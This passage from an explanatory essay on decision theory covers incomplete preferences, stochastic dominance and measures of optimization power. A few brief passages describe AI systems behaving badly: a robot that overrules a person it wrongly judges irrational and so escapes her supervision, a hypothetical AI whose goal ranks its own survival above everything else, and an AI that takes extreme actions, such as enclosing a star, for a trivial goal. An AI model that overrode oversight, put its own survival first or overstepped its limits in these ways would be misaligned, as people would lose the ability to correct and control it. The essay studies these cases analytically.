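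On the other side, Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, defends the principle that someone who is certain that neither option will turn out better isn't required to choose either one. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2014) defend a similar principle in *Decision Theory for Agents with Incomplete Preferences*. Both principles permit choosing the plain lottery. Someone who accepts this will usually reject the first premise, and Russell cites both papers as challenges to it.

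If we reject it, she is permitted to choose the plain lottery over the sweetened one but not the reversed lottery over the sweetened one. This is odd, because the plain and reversed lotteries differ only in which side of a fair coin goes with which holiday. A defender can answer that this difference matters because it determines what she would have received from the lottery she turned down. But if she cares about what she gave up, her outcomes should include it, and then the plain and reversed lotteries no longer have the same outcomes.

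A second choice on the same toss makes the principle harder to accept. Suppose she also chooses between a plain option, which gives B on heads and A on tails, and a sweetened option, which gives A+ on heads and B on tails. Again, neither option does better in either state, so the principle permits the plain one. However the coin lands, she gets one week in the mountains and one by the sea if she takes the plain option both times, and the same two weeks plus a breakfast if she takes the sweetened option both times.

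Defenders of the principle can fairly reply that it covers choices taken one at a time, and that someone who knows both choices are coming should judge them together. But they must still accept that a choice can be harmless on its own but wasteful when combined with another. This seems to strengthen the case for the sweetened lottery, though that case still depends on the premise that only probabilities matter, which doesn't follow from a ranking of outcomes.

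### Planning with partially ordered goals

*Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2022) applies these ideas to a robot bee that pollinates a garden. Its owner, Bob, distinguishes four outcomes. The best is to pollinate the tulips first and then another kind of flower. The worst is to pollinate only daisies, only orchids or nothing. The outcomes "two kinds", where the bee pollinates two kinds of flower but doesn't start with tulips, and "tulips only" fall in between, and Bob can't rank them against each other.

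That paper calls its outcome-by-outcome comparison of policies the weak ordering. *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2024) adds two alternatives. The strong ordering compares the probabilities of every upper set and is the same as stochastic dominance. For each outcome, the weak* ordering compares the chances of avoiding both that outcome and everything worse. The three orderings agree when the outcomes are fully ranked.

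An example from the 2024 paper shows how much they can differ. Outcome a is best, d is worst, and b and c rank between them but are incomparable with each other. One action gives b, c and d with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Another gives a, b and d with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5.

| Probability of | a | a or b | a or c | a, b or c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
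| Second action | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The weak ordering uses the first three columns and favours the second action. The weak* ordering uses the last three and favours the first. The strong ordering uses all four and leaves the pair unranked. Rahmani and colleagues describe the strong ordering as conservative, but the other two rank this pair only because each omits a column. The weak ordering leaves out the second action's higher risk of the worst outcome, and the weak* ordering leaves out that action's higher chance of the best one.

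Using the weak ordering only to discard dominated policies does limited harm. With finitely many outcomes, it ranks one policy strictly above another whenever the strong ordering does, and in some other cases too. So it discards every policy that the strong ordering would discard, but it may also discard one that suits some utility function consistent with the owner's ranking.

To find undominated policies, Rahmani and colleagues first write each goal in a formal language for describing the order of events. They then turn each goal into an automaton, which follows a run step by step and records whether the run has met the goal. They combine the automata with a model of the garden that gives the probabilities of the next state after each move. Every run ends in a state that shows which goals it met. For each set of end states that the chosen ordering compares, they add the objective of maximizing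 the probability of ending in that set. They prove that a policy that is Pareto-optimal for these objectives is undominated under the ordering.

A run may meet several goals at once, so the planner also needs a rule for comparing runs. Rahmani and colleagues compare the best goals that each run meets. One run is at least as good as another if each of its best goals is at least as good as some best goal of the other. As stated, this rule can oddly rank a run that meets two goals below a run that meets only one of them. Suppose "visit the library" and "visit the museum" are incomparable goals. A run that visits only the library is at least as good as one that visits both, because both runs meet the library goal. The reverse doesn't hold, because the museum goal isn't at least as good as the library goal. Bob's four outcomes exclude one another, which avoids the problem. Other users could avoid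 it by listing "visit both" as a separate goal and ranking it above the others.

In the demonstration, the bee can fly for 12 time steps. It must hide when a bird enters its cell, and it can't pollinate in the rain. For each ordering, Rahmani and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of weights for the objectives and computed the policy that maximized the weighted sum. None of the 1,000 policies dominated another, as the theorem implies.

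The policies still differ greatly. Among ten that the paper lists for the weak ordering, the chance of "two kinds" ranges from 1% to 81%, and the chance of "tulips only" from 12% to 74%. Bob's ranking gives no reason to prefer any of the ten over the others. The chance of the best outcome never exceeds about 24%, even when its objective has three quarters of the weight, because reaching it takes all 12 steps and any delay from the bird or the rain prevents it.

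The choice therefore depends mostly on the weights, which amount to a cardinal utility in which each outcome is worth the total weight of the sets that contain it. With equal weights that sum to 1, the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0 under all three orderings, but the values of the two middle outcomes depend on the ordering. The table gives the results when the bee reaches its intended cell only 70% of the time.

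| Ordering | Value of each middle outcome | Best | Two kinds | Tulips only | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1/3 | 0.8% | 82.1% | 12.0% | 5.1% |
| Strong | 1/2 | 0.2% | 93.1% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| Weak* | 2/3 | 0% | 95.3% | 0.7% | 4.0% |

As the middle outcomes become more valuable, the policy loses its small chance of the best outcome but has a lower risk of the worst. This change follows from maximizing those utilities, so we can learn little from the table about the three orderings as tests of dominance. All three policies are undominated under the strong ordering because each maximizes a utility that assigns a higher value to every better outcome.

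When the bee always reaches its intended cell, equal weights give a 24% chance of the best outcome and a 70% chance of "tulips only" under all three orderings. Rahmani and colleagues explain that the tulips are only seven steps away, so the bee can secure them and then try for a second flower. Unreliable movement makes that plan much less likely to work, and the policy switches to other flowers.

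### Sorting outcomes into layers

Handling many objectives takes a lot of computation, especially when an opponent is trying to prevent the best outcomes. Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu (2025), in *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives*, replace the objectives with a single whole number called rank. An outcome gets rank 0 if no other outcome is preferred to it. We then remove the rank 0 outcomes, give rank 1 to those to which no remaining outcome is preferred, and repeat until none remain.

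A better outcome always has a lower rank. It follows that an outcome with a lower rank is never worse than one with a higher rank, but "not worse" includes "incomparable". Suppose the patient distinguishes partial from total loss of hearing and still can't rank either against loss of sight. The layers are:

| Rank | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| 0 | Full recovery |
| 1 | Partial loss of hearing, loss of sight |
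| 2 | Total loss of hearing |
| 3 | Death |

As a ranking, this puts loss of sight above total loss of hearing and level with partial loss of hearing, but the patient accepts neither comparison. If we remove the worst outcomes first instead of the best, loss of sight is level with total loss of hearing and below partial loss of hearing. The result also depends on how much detail she uses to describe her eyesight. If she adds mild and moderate loss of sight above total loss of sight, total loss of sight falls to rank 3, below total loss of hearing, which stays at rank 2.

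Layer ranks use only the ordering, so they pass the relabelling test. But using them assumes that all outcomes in a layer are equally good, and an outcome's layer depends on which other outcomes are on the list. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that rank doesn't capture everything in an incomplete ordering. They use it only to find strategies that guarantee an undominated worst case whatever the opponent does. They show that rank is sufficient for this and that, if both players are risk-averse, any pair of such strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. They compare strategies only by the least preferred results each may produce, however unlikely, so their findings don't show that rank is suitable when probabilities matter.

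### Partial knowledge of distances

Someone who can't put numbers on outcomes may still be able to compare a few of the steps between them. Christoph Jansen and co-authors developed generalized stochastic dominance, which uses a ranking of outcomes and a ranking of exchanges between them, either of which may be incomplete. The ranking of exchanges might include, for example, the judgment that moving from death to loss of sight is a bigger improvement than moving from loss of hearing to recovery. One action dominates another if its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function that agrees with both rankings.

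For the patient, that single comparison of exchanges is enough. The cautious treatment's lead in expected utility is half of

(sight − death) − (recovery − hearing),

where each word stands for the utility of that outcome. If the first step is larger than the second, the lead is positive under every permitted utility, and the patient still doesn't have to compare the two disabilities.

The method reduces to ordinary stochastic dominance when we have no information about exchanges, and becomes expected utility when we have enough to fix the utilities up to scale and zero point. In between, we can check dominance over finitely many outcomes by linear programming, since every stated comparison is a linear constraint on the utilities. The extra verdicts aren't purely ordinal, and they fail the relabelling test unless we allow only relabellings that preserve the stated comparisons of exchanges.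 But the user can see exactly which judgements these verdicts depend on, which is harder with weights or layers.

In *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front*, Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2024) apply the method to classifiers, programs that sort data into categories. They compare classifiers on several quality measures across many datasets. The GSD-front is the set of classifiers that no other classifier strictly dominates in this sense. They also give a statistical test of whether a new classifier belongs to the GSD-front, since any collection of datasets is only a sample.

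### Forced choices

Methods that learn a person's goals from her choices usually make her pick one of two options, even when she can't compare them. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study how this affects a robot that learns a person's utility and then decides whether to act or defer to her. They prove that she will appear irrational to the robot if her options are incomparable, because she may choose at random and later reverse her choice.

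In the holiday example, she always picks the mountains with breakfast over the mountains without it, but she tosses a coin when choosing between the sea and either mountain week. A robot that infers values from how often she picks each option would conclude that the sea is exactly as good as each mountain week, although one mountain week is better than the other. No single utility function fits these choices because they violate negative transitivity, which requires that if x isn't better than y, and y isn't better than z, then x isn't better than z.

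Whether the person appears rational affects whether the robot defers to her. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the robot always remains under her supervision if she is fully rational. If her rationality is limited, it does so only if it models its uncertainty about her utility. Forced choices can therefore make a person with consistent but incomplete preferences seem to make mistakes, which gives a robot that is confident about her utility a reason to overrule her. To avoid this, Benavoli and colleagues drop the assumption that she can compare every pair.

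The simplest way to tell incomparability from a tie is to accept "I can't compare these" as an answer, as Drago and colleagues do. If people must choose, slightly improving one option can still help. Someone who reliably prefers a mountain holiday with breakfast to the same holiday without it, but tosses a coin between a seaside holiday and either of them, probably finds the seaside and mountain holidays incomparable.

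## Scoring an outcome by its percentile or rank

Stochastic dominance compares actions before their outcomes are known. Once an outcome has occurred, the ordering gives its rank among the alternatives, but finishing second may be impressive or trivial depending on how many alternatives there were. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, proposed counting the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved and dividing by the number of possible outcomes. A smaller share means the agent hit a smaller target among the possible outcomes.

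These shares can be extremely small. In Yudkowsky's example, it would take far more than a trillion random reorderings of a book's letters to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. He therefore takes minus the base-2 logarithm of the share, which gives optimization power in bits. The table shows the result for eight equally likely outcomes and the percentile score, which is the share of outcomes no better than the one achieved.

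| Outcome achieved | Share at least as good | Optimization power | Percentile score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1/8 | 3 bits | 100% |
| Second best | 2/8 | 2 bits | 87.5% |
| Third best | 3/8 | 1.42 bits | 75% |
| Fourth best | 4/8 | 1 bit | 62.5% |
| Fifth best | 5/8 | 0.68 bits | 50% |
| Sixth best | 6/8 | 0.42 bits | 37.5% |
| Seventh best | 7/8 | 0.19 bits | 25% |
| Worst | 8/8 | 0 bits | 12.5% |

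The fifth-best outcome, for example, gets log2(8/5), or 0.68 bits. Altair's *Draft* links the two scores by giving one bit to the 50th percentile and two bits to the 75th, so each further bit halves the share above the achieved outcome. The table doesn't quite match this, because the achieved outcome counts both as "at least as good" and as "no better". The mismatch disappears when there are many outcomes and each is unlikely.

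Tied outcomes get the same score. If someone tosses three coins and wants as many heads as possible, the eight sequences fall into four grades. The sequence with three heads scores 3 bits. Each of the three sequences with two heads scores 1 bit, because four of the eight sequences have at least two heads.

### Using a default distribution

Counting outcomes treats them all as equally likely, which they rarely are. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces the count with a default distribution:

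optimization power of x = −log2(default probability of an outcome at least as good as x).

A score of two bits then means the chance of doing this well without the agent was 1/4. This version also doesn't depend on how finely we divide the outcomes. If the designer of the medical system counts her five outcomes, partial recovery scores log2(5/2), or 1.32 bits. If she splits death into four causes of death, there are eight outcomes and partial recovery scores 2 bits. Under a default distribution, the four causes share the probability death had, so partial recovery's score stays the same.

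An outcome that scores k bits takes 2^k random tries to match on average, because each independent draw from the default distribution has a 1/2^k chance of being at least as good. An outcome that takes a million tries on average scores 19.9 bits. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, quotes this figure in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) and asks what "a million random tries" means. Given a default distribution, it means a million independent draws from that distribution, which have a 63% chance of producing at least one match.

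An outcome can also score well without any agent. One in a thousand default outcomes scores about 10 bits or more. More generally, the default process by definition scores k bits or more with probability at most 1/2^k.

Scores in bits add across goals that are independent by default. Suppose the default probability of doing at least as well as the agent is 1/4 on one goal and 1/8 on another. The default probability of doing at least as well on both is then 1/32, so the joint score is 5 bits, the sum of 2 and 3.

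However, this calculation counts only results that are at least as good on both goals, which is a Pareto comparison. An agent with a single overall ranking may accept a worse result on one goal in exchange for a better one on the other, so more pairs of results count as at least as good. Suppose each goal has eight equally likely outcomes and the agent gets the second-best outcome on both. Four of the 64 pairs are at least as good on both goals, which gives 4 bits. If she orders pairs by the sum of their two ranks, six pairs are at least as good overall, which gives 3.42 bits. The bits still add exactly if she gets the best outcome on both goals, because no other pair is as good.

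### Magnitude without distance

When outcomes are certain, optimization power only reproduces the preference ordering. If x is better than y, the outcomes at least as good as y include y itself and every outcome at least as good as x. So x scores higher whenever y has nonzero probability under the default process. The exception is outcomes that the default process never matches, which all score infinitely many bits even if some are better than others.

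The score therefore passes the relabelling test, but it adds a magnitude that comes from the default distribution rather than the ordering. Suppose the designer applies her ranking to two diseases, one slow and one acute, and takes each disease's untreated course as the default.

| Outcome | Slow disease, default probability | Bits | Acute disease, default probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
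| Death | 30% | 0 | 75% | 0 |
| Decline | 40% | 0.51 | 2% | 2.00 |
| No change | 20% | 1.74 | 2% | 2.12 |
| Partial recovery | 8% | 3.32 | 1% | 2.25 |
| Full recovery | 2% | 5.64 | 20% | 2.32 |

For the slow disease, the step from partial to full recovery is worth 2.3 bits and the step from death to decline is worth 0.5. For the acute disease, the same steps are worth 0.07 and 2 bits. The bits measure how much rarer one outcome is than another by default. They can't measure how much better the designer thinks it is, because her goal is the same in both cases.

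Like any ordinal score, optimization power does not measure how much better one outcome is than another. As Altair notes in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012), an agent therefore gets the same score whether the outcomes it missed were slightly or enormously better, and whether the ones it avoided were slightly or enormously worse.

Armstrong makes a related complaint in *How to measure optimisation power*. A solution might score ten thousand bits more than the best human one and be only slightly better, and he doesn't think we should fear an AI that found it. A commenter replied that this is a fact about the problem being solved. If half of all solutions already achieve at least 99% of the possible value, one bit is enough to reach that level, and another hundred bits can add at most 1%. The reply is correct, but it also means that we can't tell from someone's score how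 much good or harm she did.

A score that uses only the order of outcomes can also jump when their utilities barely change. *Optimisation Measures* (2023) lists continuity as a desirable property of a measure and proves that Yudkowsky's measure lacks it. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely, and the utility of the second best rises gradually towards that of the best. The best outcome scores 1.58 bits until the two utilities are equal, when its score drops to 0.58. This is a strange way to treat a tiny change in utility, but the change isn't tiny to someone who knows only the ordering, because a strict preference has become a tie.

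If some outcomes are incomparable, the score ranks them anyway, without a good reason. Suppose the patient who can't compare loss of hearing with loss of sight faces default probabilities of 10% for recovery, 20% for loss of hearing, 40% for loss of sight and 30% for death. The probability of an outcome at least as good as loss of hearing is 30%, and the probability of one at least as good as loss of sight is 50%. Loss of hearing therefore scores 1.74 bits and loss of sight 1 bit, only because loss of sight is more common. Scoring each by the probability of outcomes that are at most as good reverses the ranking, with 70% for loss of sight and 50% for loss of hearing. Altair's requirement that the ordering be complete avoids this problem.

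### Adding worse outcomes

Tim Tyler objected in a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* that the size of the search space is often irrelevant to how hard a problem is. Armstrong took up the point. If an agent achieves the second best of eight equally likely outcomes, its score is 2 bits. If we add eight worse outcomes that are just as likely, the score rises to 3 bits even though the agent has done nothing more, because only two of sixteen outcomes are now at least as good as the one it achieved.

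Tyler's example is a search for a short program that reproduces the human genome. He doubts that it matters whether the search covers all programs under one gigabyte or all programs under ten. Yet if every program counts equally, the larger space raises the score of the same solution by about 72 billion bits. Many searches also have no limit on program length, so there is no finite number of programs to divide by.

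Another commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined a list with one outcome in which the laws of physics hold and a huge number in which they break in different ways. Anything that "prefers" unbroken laws would then seem to be a superb optimizer.

A default distribution fully resolves the last example. The laws of physics hold by default, so the score is zero bits however many violations we list. It also resolves the other examples if the extra outcomes have no default probability. If they have some, the score should rise, because the agent has avoided something that could have happened. In the eight-outcome case, the rise to 3 bits is correct if the eight new outcomes would together have probability one half without the agent. Tyler's objection therefore defeats counting outcomes, but against the later version it only shows that someone has to justify the probabilities.

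Even with counting, adding worse outcomes doesn't change the gaps between the existing outcomes' scores. Adding eight worse outcomes to an original eight raises each original score by exactly one bit, so the best is still one bit ahead of the second best. Adding better outcomes does change the gaps. If eight better outcomes are added instead, the original best and second best score 0.83 and 0.68 bits, and the lead shrinks from 1 bit to 0.15.

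### Skill and circumstances

Armstrong points out that an idiot king has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* gives the example of a village idiot who learns the password of an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now bring about outcomes that Einstein can't, but nobody would call him more intelligent.

Armstrong doesn't regard the king as a counterexample, because he wants to know how powerful a system is, and a king is powerful. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains, rather than as bits in a single domain, so his definition excludes someone whose only advantage is a password.

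The same distinction settles most of an exchange between Armstrong and Tyler under *How to measure optimisation power*. Tyler objected that the definition sets no limit on resources, so a brain-dead program that tries every possibility would get the maximum score. Armstrong replied that the score depends on the outcome achieved. If the search would take more than a year and someone will smash the machine before then, the program scores nothing because it achieves nothing. Tyler answered that searching for ten minutes and for ten years would then get different scores. Armstrong accepted this, because he assigns the score to a whole system, including its hardware and power supply. On that reading, optimization power is undefined for an algorithm by itself.

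The score doesn't measure difficulty either. One commenter compared two tasks, each requiring ten million bits of output. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ, so only two outputs qualify and success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the output must be a music file that sounds nice. Millions of times more outputs qualify, so success scores less, even though this task is much harder than the first, which takes a few lines of code. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only to someone who sees the short program. It would be the harder of the two for someone who tries outputs at random and learns only whether each one passes. He concluded that people are impressed by a more complicated quantity, which one might build from optimization power but shouldn't confuse with it.

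This is a reasonable defence of the definition, but it leaves little of the everyday idea of achievement, since most people would want credit for the song.

A possible remedy is a default that holds the circumstances fixed. In the comments on *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, one reader suggested replacing the agent's output with random noise. For an AI that acts only through a network connection, the default would come from making every possible signal equally likely. A paralysed person wouldn't be penalised for being unable to raise an arm, because random nerve signals wouldn't raise it either. The king's random commands would still carry royal authority, so he would get credit only for choosing better commands than random ones.

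Altair objected that random output can be very destructive. A car with random controls jerks around and hits things, while a car with no driver stays still. If random controls would leave the car undamaged one time in 1,024, a driver who brings it home in one piece scores 10 bits, but the same result scores zero if the baseline is a parked car. The noise baseline separates the effect of an agent's choices from that of its machinery, but it gives a lot of credit for not misusing powerful machinery.

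### Worlds with and without the agent

Armstrong noticed that the state an agent achieves can't be among the states that could occur without it, because a complete final state of the world includes whether the agent exists. To compare them using the count, one has to treat a world with the agent and a world without it as the same outcome. He suggests ignoring some of the detail, but it is unclear which, especially if the agent has changed almost everything.

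The version with a default distribution only needs an ordering that compares worlds with the agent to worlds without it, so we don't have to pair up the worlds. If the goal is a tidy room, for example, all tidy rooms are equally good, whether or not they contain a robot. But suppose the robot's goal ranks every world in which the robot exists above every world in which it doesn't. Then no default outcome is at least as good as one in which the robot survives, so the robot's score is infinite even if it does nothing but survive.

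It is also unclear what "without the agent" means. In *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, Altair asks whether the agent's matter should be gone, whether it should be present but inactive, or whether the agent should never have existed. These options can give very different defaults. Removing a doctor from the ward this morning leaves her earlier prescriptions in place, but if she had never existed, another doctor might have held her post. Altair also counts evolution and forest fires as optimization processes, and it is hard to say what inaction would be for them.

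*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* suggests running a reference agent, perhaps one that never interferes, in the same environment and using the distribution of its results as the default. The score is then well defined, but it becomes a comparison with that particular agent.

### Does knowledge remove the surprise?

Yudkowsky describes his measure as how surprised one would be by the outcome if there were no optimizer. Garrett Baker, commenting on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, objected that someone who understands an agent well is no longer surprised by what it does. Learning how an agent works would then make it less of an optimizer, and a programmer could no longer call her own optimization algorithm an optimizer, because she knows what result it will reach.

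Altair answered that the surprise is relative to the hypothesis that there is no optimizer, which the programmer can use to calculate it without believing it. Another reply to Baker gives the example of a room-tidying robot whose owner believes that without it, the room has a 1/2,048 chance of being tidy. If the robot tidies the room, it scores 11 bits, even if she knows every line of its code and is certain that it will succeed. The score rises if she becomes more certain that the room would otherwise stay untidy.

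Another commenter argued that the world goes only one way, so the alternative in which the room stays untidy exists only in someone's mind, and a measure of what a robot does shouldn't depend on what people imagine. In reply, one can run an experiment by setting up the messy room, recording what happens with the robot, then restoring the mess and recording what happens without it.

This makes the default less subjective, but it requires more than two runs. If the room stays untidy in all of 3,000 runs without the robot, we can be 95% confident that the default chance of a tidy room is below 1/1,000, which puts the score at about 10 bits or more. The runs also have to differ. If the starting conditions were identical and the physics were deterministic, the room would always end up the same, so the score could only be zero or infinite. The probability therefore depends on which details someone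 decides to vary.

Yudkowsky also claims that a highly optimized outcome is strong evidence for an optimizer. A commenter compared this with a common mistake about significance tests. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome that scores 10 bits is then evidence against an optimizer, although the chance of doing at least that well by default is only 1/1,024. The score measures only how unlikely such a good outcome is by default. To judge whether there is an optimizer, we also need to know how likely one would be to produce the outcome that occurred.

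### A baseline that forgets the agent

In *Meaning and Agency* (2023), agent foundations researcher Abram Demski raises a problem about constructing the default from one's own beliefs. He uses an example from Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. Yudkowsky can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any single turn. To score the friend, we might compare the arrival with what would happen if the friend turned at random at each junction.

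But Yudkowsky thinks the car will reach the airport whichever way it turns at the next junction, because he knows that the friend is heading there. So the baseline has to leave out the knowledge that the friend is trying to reach the airport and keep everything else, such as the streets, the traffic and the car. Demski suspects that a general procedure for this would need an "agency detector" to find the part of the world to leave out. If so, we can use the score to check a guess about where an agent is, but not to find agents in the first place.

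Altair replied that people do this kind of forgetting all the time. When he wants to know how competent a friend is, he imagines what a typical person would do in the same situation. Demski agreed that it is often clear what to forget, but he doubts that any satisfying mathematical version can avoid relying on detecting agents. A typical person is also an agent, so Altair's baseline compares the friend with other agents rather than with random behavior. If one typical driver in 16 would arrive as early as the friend did, the friend scores 4 bits. Measured against random routes, the same drive scores 19.9 bits if one route in a million would get him there that early.

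Altair also suggests measuring how far the whole system's actual path moves up the ordering and comparing that with the average over every path the system might take. The agent's path is included in the average but barely affects it, as long as most paths don't climb nearly as far. This method doesn't delete anything, so it doesn't require a boundary around the agent. It does require deciding how much weight each possible path gets. Altair accepts this, and holds that optimization is meaningful only relative to some expectation.

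He makes the same admission in *Draft* about a rocket that carries samples back from another planet. The default could make every position between the two planets equally likely, or only the orbits that the rocket's fuel allows. Assuming more about the rocket makes its arrival less surprising. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that finding the right default is "the entire problem", since the score was meant to measure the difficulty of a task. That fairly describes the score's limits if nobody can agree on a default, but a hospital with good records of untreated patients has already solved most of the problem.

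### When scores can be compared

We can compare two scores directly if they use the same outcomes, ordering and default distribution. The ordering alone determines which agent scores higher, but the difference in bits also shows how much rarer the better outcome is by default. An outcome that scores 5 bits is four times as rare as one that scores 3.

Scores for different goals don't support comparisons of agents' abilities. As a commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out, two otherwise identical agents may score differently because one has an easy task and the other an impossible one. The goal also limits the maximum score, because no agent can score more than the best outcome does. Another commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin doesn't come up heads on its next toss. It might vaporize the coin, enclose a star to collect energy and search the universe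 for signs that it was tricked, but it could never score more than about one bit.

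## Averaging rank scores over uncertain outcomes

Bits and percentiles score an outcome that has already occurred. An agent choosing between actions with uncertain outcomes needs a score for each action, and the obvious candidate is the average score of that action's possible outcomes. *Optimisation Measures*, by Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, extends Yudkowsky's measure this way, defining an action's optimization power as the average number of bits over its possible outcomes.

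If an action yields outcome x with probability p(x), and s(x) is the outcome's score, the action's average score is the sum of p(x)·s(x) over all outcomes. This is expected utility with s as the utility function. So an agent who picks the action with the highest average rank score is maximizing expected utility, though her ranking of outcomes alone doesn't determine the utilities she uses.

Rank scores never give a better outcome a lower number, so a dominating action never has a lower average score than the action it dominates. When two actions' tail probabilities cross, neither dominates, and which one has the higher average depends on the gaps between the outcomes' scores.

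Suppose there are eight equally likely default outcomes. One action has a 60% chance of giving the best and a 40% chance of giving the fourth best, while another is certain to give the second best. Neither action dominates the other, because the first could turn out better or worse than the second.

| | Average bits | Average percentile | Average rank (0 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% best, 40% fourth best | 2.2 | 0.85 | 5.8 |
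| Second best for certain | 2.0 | 0.875 | 6.0 |

The gamble has a better average score than the certain outcome in bits, but a worse one in percentiles and ranks. In bits, the second best outcome is halfway between the fourth best and the best, so the gamble scores better if its chance of the best is above 1/2. In percentiles, the second best is two thirds of the way from the fourth best to the best, so that chance has to be above 2/3.

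The logarithm causes this disagreement. It never changes which of two certain outcomes scores higher, but it can change which option has the higher average. We could instead average the number of random tries needed to match each outcome, which is 8 for the best, 4 for the second best and 2 for the fourth best. If the gamble's chance of the best outcome falls to 40%, the gamble still scores higher than the certain outcome in average tries (4.4 against 4), but lower in average bits (1.8 against 2).

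Someone who maximizes average bits will also accept very long odds. Suppose the default process matches some outcome once in 2^1000 tries, so that outcome scores 1,000 bits. A 1% chance of it, with the worst outcome otherwise, averages 10 bits. A guaranteed outcome that the process matches once in 1,000 tries scores 9.97 bits. Average percentile strongly favours the guaranteed outcome, at 0.999 against about 0.01 for the gamble.

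### Where the distances come from

Average percentile and average rank agree in the example because the eight outcomes are equally likely by default, but they can disagree when some outcomes are more likely by default than others. The designer's first treatment leads to decline (30%) or partial recovery (70%), and her second leads to death (40%) or full recovery (60%). The table shows both treatments' scores against the untreated course of the slow disease and of the acute disease from the previous section.

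| | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank (0 to 4) | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Average percentile, slow disease | 0.896 | 0.720 |
| Average bits, slow disease | 2.48 | 3.39 |
| Average percentile, acute disease | 0.791 | 0.900 |
| Average bits, acute disease | 2.18 | 1.39 |

Percentiles and bits lead to opposite verdicts for each disease, and each score's verdict reverses from one disease to the other. The percentile gap between neighbouring outcomes is the default probability of the better one. For the slow disease, the step from death to decline is 0.40, because 40% of untreated patients decline, while the step from partial to full recovery is only 0.02. In bits, the step from partial to full recovery is the larger one, because a result at least as good as partial recovery is five times as likely as full recovery. For the acute disease, the top step is larger in percentiles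 and the bottom step is larger in bits.

The treatments' effects and the designer's ranking are the same in both cases. Only what happens to untreated patients differs, and it is hard to see why that should determine how much risk of death to accept for a better chance of full recovery.

Equally spaced ranks avoid the default distribution, but they depend on which outcomes the designer lists. Suppose she adds a grade that neither treatment can produce. If it falls between decline and partial recovery, the first treatment averages 3.1 and the second 3.0, so the first leads. If it falls between partial and full recovery, the second leads by 3.0 to 2.4.

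Bits and percentiles avoid this problem, but both work poorly for actions that bring about outcomes that never happen by default. If untreated patients never recover fully, full recovery scores infinitely many bits. A treatment with a 1% chance of full recovery then scores the same as one with a 99% chance, even if the second treatment dominates. Partial and full recovery both get a percentile score of 100%, since each is at least as good as everything that happens by default.

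Basing scores on default probabilities doesn't narrow the choice of utilities. If every outcome has a nonzero default probability, better outcomes always have lower default tail probabilities, so any strictly increasing utility is a function of the default tail probability. Bits and percentiles are two such functions, and the ordering alone gives no reason to prefer either.

### The chance of meeting a target

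An outcome's percentile is the probability that a random draw from the default distribution is no better than that outcome. An action's average percentile is therefore the probability that the action does at least as well as an independent draw from the default distribution. In the eight-outcome example, this is 85% for the gamble and 87.5% for the certain outcome. The default distribution itself scores 56.25% instead of 50% because ties count in the action's favour.

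*Expected Utility Without Utility* (Castagnoli and Li Calzi, 1996) shows that any expected utility can be read this way if the utility function is bounded and meets a mild continuity condition. If we rescale the utilities to run from 0 to 1, they have the form of cumulative probabilities, so we can treat an outcome's utility as the probability that it is at least as good as a random target. The action's expected utility is then the probability that its outcome meets a target drawn independently of it.

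In the earlier example, a treatment cures 80% of patients and kills the rest, while doing nothing leaves everyone unchanged. If "unchanged" has utility 0.5, the target is equally likely to be "unchanged" or "healthy". Treatment then meets the target 80% of the time, and doing nothing meets it 50% of the time. If "unchanged" has utility 0.9, the target is "unchanged" with probability 90%, so doing nothing meets it 90% of the time, more often than treatment, which still meets it 80% of the time.

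Castagnoli and Li Calzi call this a "cardinal measure of an ordinal assessment". Comparing an outcome with the target requires only an ordering, and the cardinal part is a probability. The difference in utility between two outcomes is the probability that the target ranks above the worse outcome but not above the better one.

We can use this to see what we assume when we average bits. Dividing the bits in the eight-outcome example by 3 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gaps between them give the chance that each outcome is the target.

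| Outcome | Chance of being the target, average percentile | Chance of being the target, average bits |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Second best | 12.5% | 19.5% |
| Third best | 12.5% | 13.8% |
| Fourth best | 12.5% | 10.7% |
| Fifth best | 12.5% | 8.8% |
| Sixth best | 12.5% | 7.4% |
| Seventh best | 12.5% | 6.4% |
| Worst | 12.5% | 0% |

Average bits therefore measure success against a more demanding target, with a one-third chance that only the best outcome meets it. If the default distribution allows ever rarer and better outcomes, bits have no maximum, so no probability distribution for the target can reproduce them.

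Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, prove a similar equivalence for Savage's axioms, so nobody can tell from an agent's choices whether she maximizes expected utility or the probability of meeting an uncertain target. These axioms are a standard set of conditions on choice that yields both probabilities and utilities. Bordley and LiCalzi recommend the language of targets because people then only have to judge probabilities. In one example, three executives put the lowest acceptable profit at 8–12%, 9–11% and 10–14%. They can discuss the evidence for each range, which is harder with three utility functions.

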